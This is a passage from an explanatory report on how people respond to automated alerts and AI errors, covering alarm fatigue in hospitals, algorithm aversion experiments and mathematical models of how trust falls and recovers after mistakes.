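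Ancker and colleagues conclude that the records did not support desensitisation. That is fair for these six reminders, but the test could easily have missed an effect. The typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, which the researchers acknowledge could have hidden desensitisation. Clinicians may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before a new one was introduced. The researchers also cite a trial of alerts asking doctors to refer patients to a clinical study, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

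Some evidence also counts against the overload explanation. An influential review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship, across studies, between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Nobody checked whether the overrides in New York were appropriate, so a deployer can't tell from a low acceptance rate there whether patients were at risk.

### How quickly nurses respond

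Response times measure the danger that worries hospitals more directly. In their 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present, they timed how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms that patient had set off in the previous two hours.

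| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, one ward alarm in ten went unanswered for over an hour. A hospital that tracked only the median would have missed this slowdown. This highest category contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so the exact times are uncertain, but the overall trend was statistically significant in both units.

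All three explanations could account for the trend. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also need more care, which leaves the nurse less time to respond. The nurse may have stopped noticing the repeated sound. Or the nurse may have checked several times, found the child well, and reasonably expected the next alarm to be false. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and they say only that alarm fatigue could explain the findings.

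Paine and colleagues describe an earlier study of adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no measurable difference. This suggests that nurses were slowed by the total number of alarms rather than by false alarms in particular, but the 12-second difference is small.

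Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours in one unit of the same hospital. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to all alarms, but less than one minute to respond to the actionable ones, according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from the hospital, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The summary concludes that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

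This is the best evidence for reasoned judgement, because overload or desensitisation alone would have delayed the important responses as well. It rests on no more than 50 alarms, however, and some nurses may already have been watching the sickest children closely. Other results from the study point to a mixture of causes:

- Nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and were slower when family members were at the bedside. Both fit judgement, since a parent can call for help.
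- Nurses with only one patient responded faster, which fits overload.
- Responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which fits tiredness or desensitisation.
- Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster. They may not have become desensitised yet, or may not have learned which alarms to ignore.

The effect of parents' presence on how quickly nurses respond to alarms may depend on the unit. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study in neonatal intensive care, many nurses reported responding faster when parents were in the room.

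Not responding to an alarm can also be a deliberate decision. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study in which nurses did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they judged that the child needed no further assessment or treatment. Counting every unanswered alarm as fatigue would greatly exaggerate the problem.

### Alerts from sepsis prediction models

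Hospitals now also use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) cites an increase in mortality of about 8% for each hour without treatment. Because delay is so dangerous, even an alert that is usually false can be worth a quick check. Many of the trainee doctors in that study found their hospital's sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Their opinion is a warning sign of alarm fatigue, but it doesn't show that they ignored alerts for patients who had sepsis.

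Their complaint is plausible given how such models perform. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that alerts were most frequent right after admission at every hospital it covered. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would have cut the number of alerts substantially, but the share of true alerts would still have been low.

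Silencing alerts can also make it harder to study how clinicians respond, because a hospital might blame its doctors for missing warnings they never received. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated silencing for another hospital system. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a case with sepsis above a case without, fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Patients who went on to develop sepsis had often set off an early false alert, and silencing hid the later alerts that would have been useful.

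### Where false alarms did less damage

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will pass too close together. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 of these alerts from US control centres, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

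A missed conflict could kill hundreds of people, so controllers have a strong reason to take alerts seriously. But nurses have a similar reason, so the stakes can't fully explain the difference. Access to other evidence probably matters more. Controllers are already watching the aircraft on radar, so they can check an alert at a glance, while a nurse may have to leave one patient to look at another. Controllers can also often see why an alert is false. If they know that a climbing aircraft is about to level off, for example, a false alert about it gives them little reason to distrust the next one.

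The evidence on tornado warnings is mixed. About three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they took protective action. The residents didn't know the share, and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

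One study measured casualties and the other used people's own reports of their behaviour, so they don't contradict each other outright. The effect is also likely to be weaker than in a hospital. A household may get only a few tornado warnings a year, which gives people little chance to become desensitised, and they can check a warning by looking at the sky or turning on the television. When a severe storm arrives but produces no tornado, people may regard the warning as a near miss rather than a mistake.

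A user who sees an AI alert beside the evidence for it is in a similar position to the controller, while a user who receives only the alert is in a similar position to the ward nurses. In Bonafide and colleagues' 2015 study, the nurses received text messages that gave a room number and the word "monitor", but no clinical information.

### What counts as measuring fatigue

Researchers have never settled on a definition of alarm fatigue. In 2011 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation held a summit on the subject with US regulators and hospital safety bodies. Its report, *Clinical Alarms* (2011), states that there was no standard definition and offers several interpretations, including a nurse overwhelmed by 350 alarm conditions per patient per day, a patient who can't rest because of the noise, and a failure of the whole system.

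Fourteen years later, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many still did not formally define alarm fatigue. They report 27 distinct methods of measuring it, but this overstates the variety because nine are the same nurses' questionnaire used in different studies. Sixteen of the 27 are questionnaires, and six use direct observation or measurement. The findings also conflict, with one study reporting more fatigue among staff with over ten years' experience and others reporting less.

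Michels and colleagues propose a definition of alarm fatigue that includes repeated exposure to alarms, sensory overload, emotional strain, and desensitisation or reduced responsiveness. It describes the experience well, but it combines causes with effects, and a study could find one part without the others. For example, a nurse can feel exhausted by alarms and still answer every important one, or miss important alarms without feeling exhausted.

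Anyone who claims to have measured alarm fatigue should say what they measured. A questionnaire shows how burdened staff feel. An override rate shows how often staff override alarms, but not whether they were right to. Response times show delay, which matters much less if the nurse already knows that the patient is safe. To show that fatigue is endangering patients, a hospital needs to know how often staff miss actionable alarms or respond to them late, and whether this gets worse with greater exposure to alarms when workload and the share of alarms that are actionable stay the same.

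## Foreseeing when users give up on an AI they have seen fail

Users can abandon an AI adviser more easily than a hospital alarm, because they can usually do the work themselves or ask someone else. The term algorithm aversion comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments.

### What people did after watching a model make mistakes

In Study 1, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used application details such as test scores and interview quality to predict how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of the class. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same information. It was a forecasting formula rather than AI in today's sense.

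The experiment had two stages. In the first, three groups of 90 people practised on 15 students without pay and saw the right answer after each one. One group made their own forecasts, another watched the model's, and the third did both. A control group of 91 skipped the practice. In the second stage, everyone could earn $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Nobody could adjust the model's forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) proposed allowing such adjustments as a remedy.

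The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Most of the control group chose the model, but most people who had watched it make forecasts chose their own forecasts instead. Watching their own mistakes did not make people significantly more likely to choose the model.

Studies 3a and 3b moved the experiment online, where people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. In Study 4, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, instead of their own. The table compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the model's. The last column is an estimate calculated from the paper's significance tests, assuming that about half of the people compared chose the model.

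| Study | People | Forecasts | Human's extra error in practice | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students, model or self | 15% | about 40 points |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers, model or self | 97% | about 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers, model or self | 90% | about 16 points |
| 4 | 354 | MBA students, model or another person | 15% | about 24 points |

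Study 2 is missing because all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts. It tested three payment rules, and participants remained reluctant to use the model under all of them.

The drop was smallest in the airline task, where the model's advantage was largest, so people may have given some weight to how much better it was. But the airline studies also differed in other ways. For example, participants practised on ten cases instead of 15 and bet on a single forecast.

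Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better. In Study 1, even the 61 people whose own forecasts were worse than the model's were about 33 percentage points less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts. In Study 3a, the same gap was about ten percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

### High hopes beforehand

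Participants in Study 1 also estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth. They answered after placing their bets, so some may have been justifying their choice.

| What people had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
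| *Actual share, from average earnings* | *18%* | *14%* |

Every group was far too optimistic. People who watched only the model gave it 28%, which was closer to the truth than the control group's 47%. But they still overrated themselves, so the model now looked like the worse choice. People who had seen both still rated the model slightly higher on average, but most of them bet on themselves.

People who saw only the model's forecasts also had good reason to be unimpressed. Its practice forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average, and guessing the 50th percentile for every student would have been off by about 25. These people had no way of knowing that human forecasts were off by nearly 27.

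Other experiments confirm that people often expect a lot of algorithms before they see them fail. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off) and let them revise their guess. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. The difference was similar when people predicted how songs would rank in the charts and whether two strangers would be attracted to each other.

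Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task without the practice stage. 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's forecast, and 66% chose it over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues' control group had been roughly evenly split on the same task, so this starting preference isn't fixed. It also seems to surprise specialists, because the 119 researchers Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to favour human advice.

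Unlike the public, seventy national security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave little weight to advice from any source. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. If a deployer's users are experts, they may therefore make little use of the AI from the first day, before they have seen it make any mistakes.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found that people who thought AI chatbots had written a set of answers accepted about as many of them as people who thought economists had. In her experiment, 349 people in the UK judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each correct judgement. A control group didn't know who had written the answers. All three groups saw the same five answers, two of which were wrong. For questions with a clear mathematical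 answer, Antoniou could rule out only differences of more than about 15 percentage points in the share of answers accepted.

Participants in Antoniou's experiment didn't learn which answers were wrong until the end, and Logg and colleagues' participants got no feedback on the algorithm. Both studies are evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, but neither tests how people react after seeing one fail. Together with the 2015 results, they suggest that aversion is largely disappointment. People start with high expectations of the algorithm, and its mistakes lower those expectations without changing their opinion of the alternative.

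### Whether the same mistake costs an algorithm more

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed a different cause: people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route shrugs it off, but a driver whose satnav picks it hesitates to use the device again. In all four studies that allowed a comparison, people who had seen the model's forecasts had less confidence in it than people who had not. Confidence in the human fell only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant.

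These experiments weren't a direct test because the model and the humans made different mistakes. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) made the mistakes identical. They told 594 people about a college that was testing how well its admissions process identified applicants who would fail to graduate. Either a human officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 such applicants. The researchers also varied whether the officer or the algorithm was the established method, which they described as ten years old, widely used and essential to the system.

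When humans were the established method, 55% of participants still recommended human officers after reading about these mistakes, while 11% still recommended an algorithm that had made them. When the algorithm was the established method, 18% still recommended the humans and 19% the algorithm. In a second scenario, about faulty loudspeakers, participants were more likely to keep recommending whichever method was established. With humans established, 48% still recommended the human and 6% the algorithm. With the algorithm established, 7% still recommended the human and 31% the algorithm.

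So much of the asymmetry seems to be a bias against whichever method is new. People still rated the algorithm's mistakes as more serious under both descriptions, but the gap in the admissions scenario fell from 0.78 to 0.31 points on a six-point scale. Participants were judging fictional organisations, and they read test results for only one of the two methods, so rejecting it meant choosing a method whose results they had not seen. Still, users will probably be least forgiving when an AI has just replaced a familiar human process.

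The kind of mistake matters as well. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. They ran four experiments:

- In Experiment 1, people avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but less so if the researchers had first boosted their expertise.
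- In Experiment 2, which involved estimating quantities, blatant mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot.
- Experiment 3 directly replicated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to its result.
- Experiment 4 repeated the comparison of blatant and subtle mistakes with a large language model on a reasoning task, and found the same difference.

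In Experiments 2 and 4, people avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This weakens the claim that people hold algorithms to a special standard. It also suggests that a deployer can learn more about when users will give up from a list of the AI's most foolish-looking mistakes than from its average error rate. The quiz players who asked to mute an AI after its "Willy Wonka" answer were reacting to such a mistake.

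A plausible explanation for the effect of expertise is that novices can judge an adviser only by the mistakes they recognise, while people who know the task can also tell when the other answers are good. But this would apply only to experts who consider the advice, and the security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study mostly disregarded it.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes another explanation, which Dietvorst has since worked on with Soaham Bharti. They suggest that people will accept a higher risk of a very bad forecast for a chance of an exceptionally accurate one, and that human forecasts offer that chance because they vary more than a model's. This fits the earlier results only in part, because people in the airline studies thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, including in the groups that had turned away from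 it.

High stakes seem to make the problem worse. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which an algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert. People were less willing to use it when the decision had serious consequences, which is when choosing the weaker option does the most harm.

### Too much reaction or too little?

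Generative AI often fails at things that people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard, so it might put people off more than older software did. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested this with 577 US adults. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams for some people and all on the most complex for others.

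Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves. They earned $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen, each use would be worth that rate times $0.50.

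| Errors in ten | Value at that success rate | Mean bid | Bid as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 84% |

As errors rose from one to five, the value of the tool fell by 20 cents, or 44%, while bids fell by six cents, or 22%. By this measure, people reacted too little to the errors. But they also bid less than the tool was worth at every error rate, and they undervalued the best tool most. A deployer could therefore diagnose over-rejection from the level of the bids alone, or the opposite from the change alone.

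The low bids are the weaker evidence, because people may have bid low for other reasons. Writing a prompt takes effort, and people may have doubted that their own prompts would work as well as the ones they had watched. They may also have disliked the risk of losing money. The effort was the same however many errors people had seen, so it can't explain why seeing more errors lowered bids so little.

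Participants' doubts about their own prompts could explain part of it. Someone who expected only 60% of their prompts to be good enough would value the tool at $0.27 after one error and $0.15 after five, and that 12-cent fall is still twice the fall in bids. Strong prior beliefs could explain more. If participants' expectations of AI tools were as firm as if they had watched about 23 diagrams before the experiment, ten more should have changed their estimate by only about 30% as much as the raw success rates suggest. That is roughly what happened. But participants had never used this tool, so it isn't obvious that they should have been so sure of it.

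Errors on easy diagrams didn't reliably lower bids more than errors on hard ones. Mean bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference that could be chance. The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors on easy diagrams, they bid about nine cents less than people who often did. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

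This doesn't contradict the findings on blatant mistakes. The experiment varied how hard the diagrams were to make, but participants could always see whether the result was right. Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how easily people could recognise the mistake.

The small fall in bids is compatible with people abandoning the model in 2015 because the two experiments measured different things. A small loss of confidence can lower a bid by a few cents, but it changes a choice between two forecasters only if the user's opinion of the preferred one drops below their opinion of the other. In Study 1, the control group rated the model only ten points above themselves, so a moderate loss of confidence was enough to reverse that ranking. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

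To predict whether users will leave, a deployer needs to know how many errors they will see and how much better they think the AI is than the alternative. Users who think they could do the job nearly as well themselves may leave after a few errors, while those with no other way to do it will probably complain but keep using the AI.

### How caution spreads to other tasks and other systems

People now use one AI assistant for many kinds of work, and a failure at one kind may discourage them from using it for another that it does well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested this with 240 people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Each person worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in random order, and chose each time whether to answer or let the AI answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar,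 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each question, people saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People's estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points lower they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points lower at the start of the next. If one user finishes the grammar questions thinking the AI is right 50% of the time, and another finishes thinking it is right 80% of the time, the first user's estimate will be about 9 to 13 points lower than the second's at the start of the travel task.

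Biswas and colleagues also measured how strongly these estimates affected people's decisions to let the AI answer. Together, the two results imply that a user with a 50% chance of handing over a travel problem would have about a 45% chance after the worse experience with grammar. The effect on any one decision is modest, but it could last if the user then hands over less work and so sees the AI succeed less often.

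Personality may explain part of the correlation, since people who are generally trusting give high ratings in every task. But the order of the tasks was random, so personality can't explain why the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted expectations in the next when the researchers left out people's own ratings.

The researchers treated any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict. An assistant's poor performance on one task is some evidence about its general quality, and a sensible user would take it into account until they had better evidence. In this experiment it happened to mislead people, because the AI's accuracy always changed between tasks, rising from 30% to either 60% or 90%, or falling from 90% to either 30% or 60%.

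Within each task, people changed their minds too slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If someone's current estimate is *m*, and their earlier expectations carry as much weight as *n* observed answers, then after the *t*-th answer the estimate should change by

(*x* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*),

where *x* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. For example, if *m* is 70% and *n* is 9, an error on the first answer should lower the estimate by seven points, to 63%. A correct answer should raise it by three. People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far.

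To find *n* for each person, the researchers asked them beforehand how much one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. People's estimates changed less than these predictions implied. However, the predictions are rough, and noise in them would make people look slower to adjust than they were. The result agrees with the small fall in bids for the diagram tool. It also means that a user who starts a new task with low expectations of the AI will take longer than they should to discover that it is good at the task.

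Distrust can also spread from one AI system to another. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that after people saw one algorithm perform poorly, they were less willing to use unrelated ones. The researchers attribute this to people losing belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found in four experiments that people generalised from an AI's error to other AI systems more than from a comparable human error to other people. This seemed to be because they believed that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

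Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoided algorithmic advice because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. People who think an error is a fixed defect can reasonably expect it to happen again, and perhaps to happen in similar products.

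Some of this generalisation is reasonable, since two products may run on the same underlying model and share its faults. Distrusting a medical image classifier because a chatbot invented a legal case is much less reasonable. A deployer introducing a new system should find out which AI tools the staff have already used and how those failed, because those failures may explain part of the early reaction to the new system. The three-to-four-point figure comes from one assistant doing three tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how large that part will be.

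### Comparing the AI with the real alternative

Giving up on an AI is a mistake only if what the user does instead is worse. By that test, the people in Study 1 who bet on themselves were usually wrong, because it cost them about $0.40 on average. At work, the comparison also has to include the time each method takes and the cost of the errors that get through. If *t* is the time per case, *e* the share of cases with an error left after any review, and *L* the cost of each such error, then the AI is worth using when

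*t*(AI) + *e*(AI) × *L* < *t*(alternative) + *e*(alternative) × *L*.

Suppose an insurance clerk handles 100 claims, of which 80 are routine and 20 are complex. Working alone, she takes six minutes per claim. If an AI drafts each decision, she takes two minutes to review the draft. Any error that gets through takes two hours to fix.

| | 80 routine claims | 20 complex claims | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
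| Errors left, working alone | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Errors left, with the AI | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total minutes, working alone | 1,200 | 360 | 1,560 |
| Total minutes, with the AI | 640 | 1,000 | 1,640 |

If the clerk has to choose one method for all claims, she is right to give up the AI, because using it takes her 80 minutes more per 100 claims than working without it. But if she can choose for each type of claim, the best policy is to use the AI for routine claims and do the complex ones herself, which takes 1,000 minutes in total. Giving up the AI altogether takes 560 minutes more than that. She loses this time when the AI's failures on complex claims make her too cautious to use it for routine ones.

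The answer also depends on how long each error takes to fix. If each took only 30 minutes, using the AI for everything would take 560 minutes, compared with 840 for working alone. Abandoning the AI would then be a clear mistake, even though using it produces 50% more errors. The two methods take the same total time when each error takes 100 minutes to fix.

The calculation should use what would actually happen to the claims without the AI. If the clerk has no time to do them herself, and they would wait a month or go to an untrained temp, the figures for her working alone don't apply.

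It should also count only the errors that get past her review. A blatant mistake may put her off the most, but she will usually catch it and correct it in a minute or two. A subtle mistake in a complex claim could waste two hours, and she may never connect it with the AI. When she sees a blatant mistake, it makes sense to check a sample of similar claims for subtler ones before deciding whether to stop using the AI for such claims.

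## Foreseeing how users learn from errors, with and without feedback

Users can learn from an AI's errors only if they find out about them. In many of the experiments described so far, people learned the right answer within seconds, but at work they may learn it months later or never. People make different mistakes with and without quick feedback, so a deployer needs to know both how often the AI is wrong and what users will find out.

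### Trust as a running count

Suppose a user keeps a mental count of a system's successes (*S*) and failures (*F*), and trusts it at *S* / (*S* + *F*). A user who starts with 8 successes and 2 failures trusts the system at 0.80. These starting numbers can represent real experience or the user's expectations of a new system. Each success adds 1 to *S*, and each failure adds a weight *w* to *F*. If failures make a stronger impression than successes, *w* is greater than 1.

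| | Failure counts as 1 | Failure counts as 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after one error | 8/11 = 0.73 | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.80 | 4 | 12 |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. When *w* is 1, the model is the same as the Bayes' rule formula in the previous section.

If trust was *t* before an error of weight *w*, restoring it takes *w* × *t* / (1 − *t*) successes. A user with 95% trust needs 19 successes to make up for an error of weight 1, and 57 for one of weight 3. This number doesn't depend on how much experience the user has, though the size of the drop does. After 80 successes and 20 failures, an error of weight 3 lowers trust only from 80% to 78%, but restoring it still takes 12 successes.

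Even when *w* is 1, an error changes high trust more than a success does. Starting from 8 and 2, a success raises trust by about 0.02 and an error lowers it by 0.07. A user who reacts more strongly to errors than to successes is therefore not necessarily biased.

If a system is right a fraction *r* of the time, users' trust in it eventually settles at *r* / (*r* + *w*(1 − *r*)), where *w* is how much a failure counts relative to a success. If failures count three times as much as successes, trust settles at 0.75 for a system that is right 90% of the time and at 0.57 for one that is right 80% of the time. The user of the second system sees about four successes for every error, too few to fully restore trust.

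Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed a version of this model and fitted it to data from 39 people. Each person steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats, with help from a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. For most, failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models, but it needed a fresh trust rating every ten trials to be this accurate. It fitted badly for some people whose trust swung up and down and for four who reported almost no trust throughout.

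The running count also gives old and recent outcomes equal weight, which people don't seem to do. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments in which students identified ships with the help of automated advice. The advice's accuracy changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% and back. The latest outcomes had a large effect on the students' estimates of that accuracy, but the estimates still lagged behind the changes and never fully caught up.

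One alternative, the delta rule, moves trust a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. If the fraction is 10%, an error lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.72 and four successes restore it, much as in the running count. The two models differ for an experienced user. After 800 successes and 200 failures, one more error of weight 1 lowers trust by less than a tenth of a percentage point under the running count, but by eight points under the delta rule. If people learn this way, years of good performance will protect their trust from a new error less than a deployer might hope.

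### Recovery after confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that trust can be slow to recover. Participants played a betting game with 60 questions about made-up facts, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each question, they saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. They then learned whether they had won.

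The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to when it was right. After the first ten questions, however, it gave some groups a run of wrong answers, each with at least 70% confidence, before returning to normal.

| Confident errors in the run | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements correct after question 40 | Later earnings per question |
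|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The effect of a single confident error could have been due to chance. After five such errors, people's bets were no higher in the last 20 questions than before, although they were judging the AI's answers almost as well as the group that saw none. Their caution cost them money, because a right judgement won as much as a wrong one lost. Someone who is right 90% of the time should therefore bet the full ten cents.

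The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. People could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a low bet shows that they were unsure whether it was right, which isn't quite the same as thinking it inaccurate. The game also took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction.

People also became less willing to bet after the AI gave five right answers with misleadingly low confidence, though the drop was smaller than after five confident errors. In another version, confident errors on one type of question, such as maths, also lowered bets on trivia, by a little over half as much. This fits the carry-over between tasks described in the previous section.

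### Severe errors and late errors

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested whether the severity and timing of an error affect users' trust. They asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. For some, the AI made no mistakes. For the rest, it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. This mistake was either severe or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

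Average trust was 3.03 when errors were severe and 3.27 when they were minor. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last.

The effect was clear only in the military scenario, where people who saw a severe error at the end rated their trust 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. In the social media scenario, no difference was large enough to rule out chance. Each combination of conditions had only about 23 people. Among just the people who saw an error, the evidence that the effect of severity depended on timing was weaker (*p* = 0.08).

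The running count can't explain an effect of timing, because 13 successes and one failure give the same total in any order. The delta rule can, since a late error leaves no time for trust to recover. But people gave only one rating, so the experiment can't show how long the low trust would have lasted. A deployer who surveys staff the day after a serious error will probably measure trust near its lowest point and should survey them again some weeks later. People may not always forgive early errors so easily, though. Freel and colleagues cite an earlier robot study in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning than at the end.

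When errors are severe, users have good reason to check output more carefully, because accepting a wrong output does more harm, but severity is a weaker reason to expect more errors. A single question about "trust" doesn't separate how cautious users are from how many errors they expect, so a low rating after a severe error doesn't necessarily mean that they have misjudged the error rate.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

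Besides raising or lowering their overall trust in an AI, people can learn to interpret its stated confidence, a process Li and Steyvers (2026) studied in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so participants could base their judgements only on its confidence.

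| The AI's stated confidence | Judgements correct, first ten trials | Judgements correct, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards and errors. If the AI states a confidence of *c*, the user believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

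ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *s* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

*b* is the user's baseline trust and *s* is the weight the user gives the AI's confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and *v*, so an unexpected outcome changes the user's beliefs more than an expected one.

In the group whose AI was too confident, the average values of *b* and *s* imply that participants would at first have accepted any answer with a stated confidence above about 25%. By the end, their cutoff was about 66%, below the ideal of 75%.

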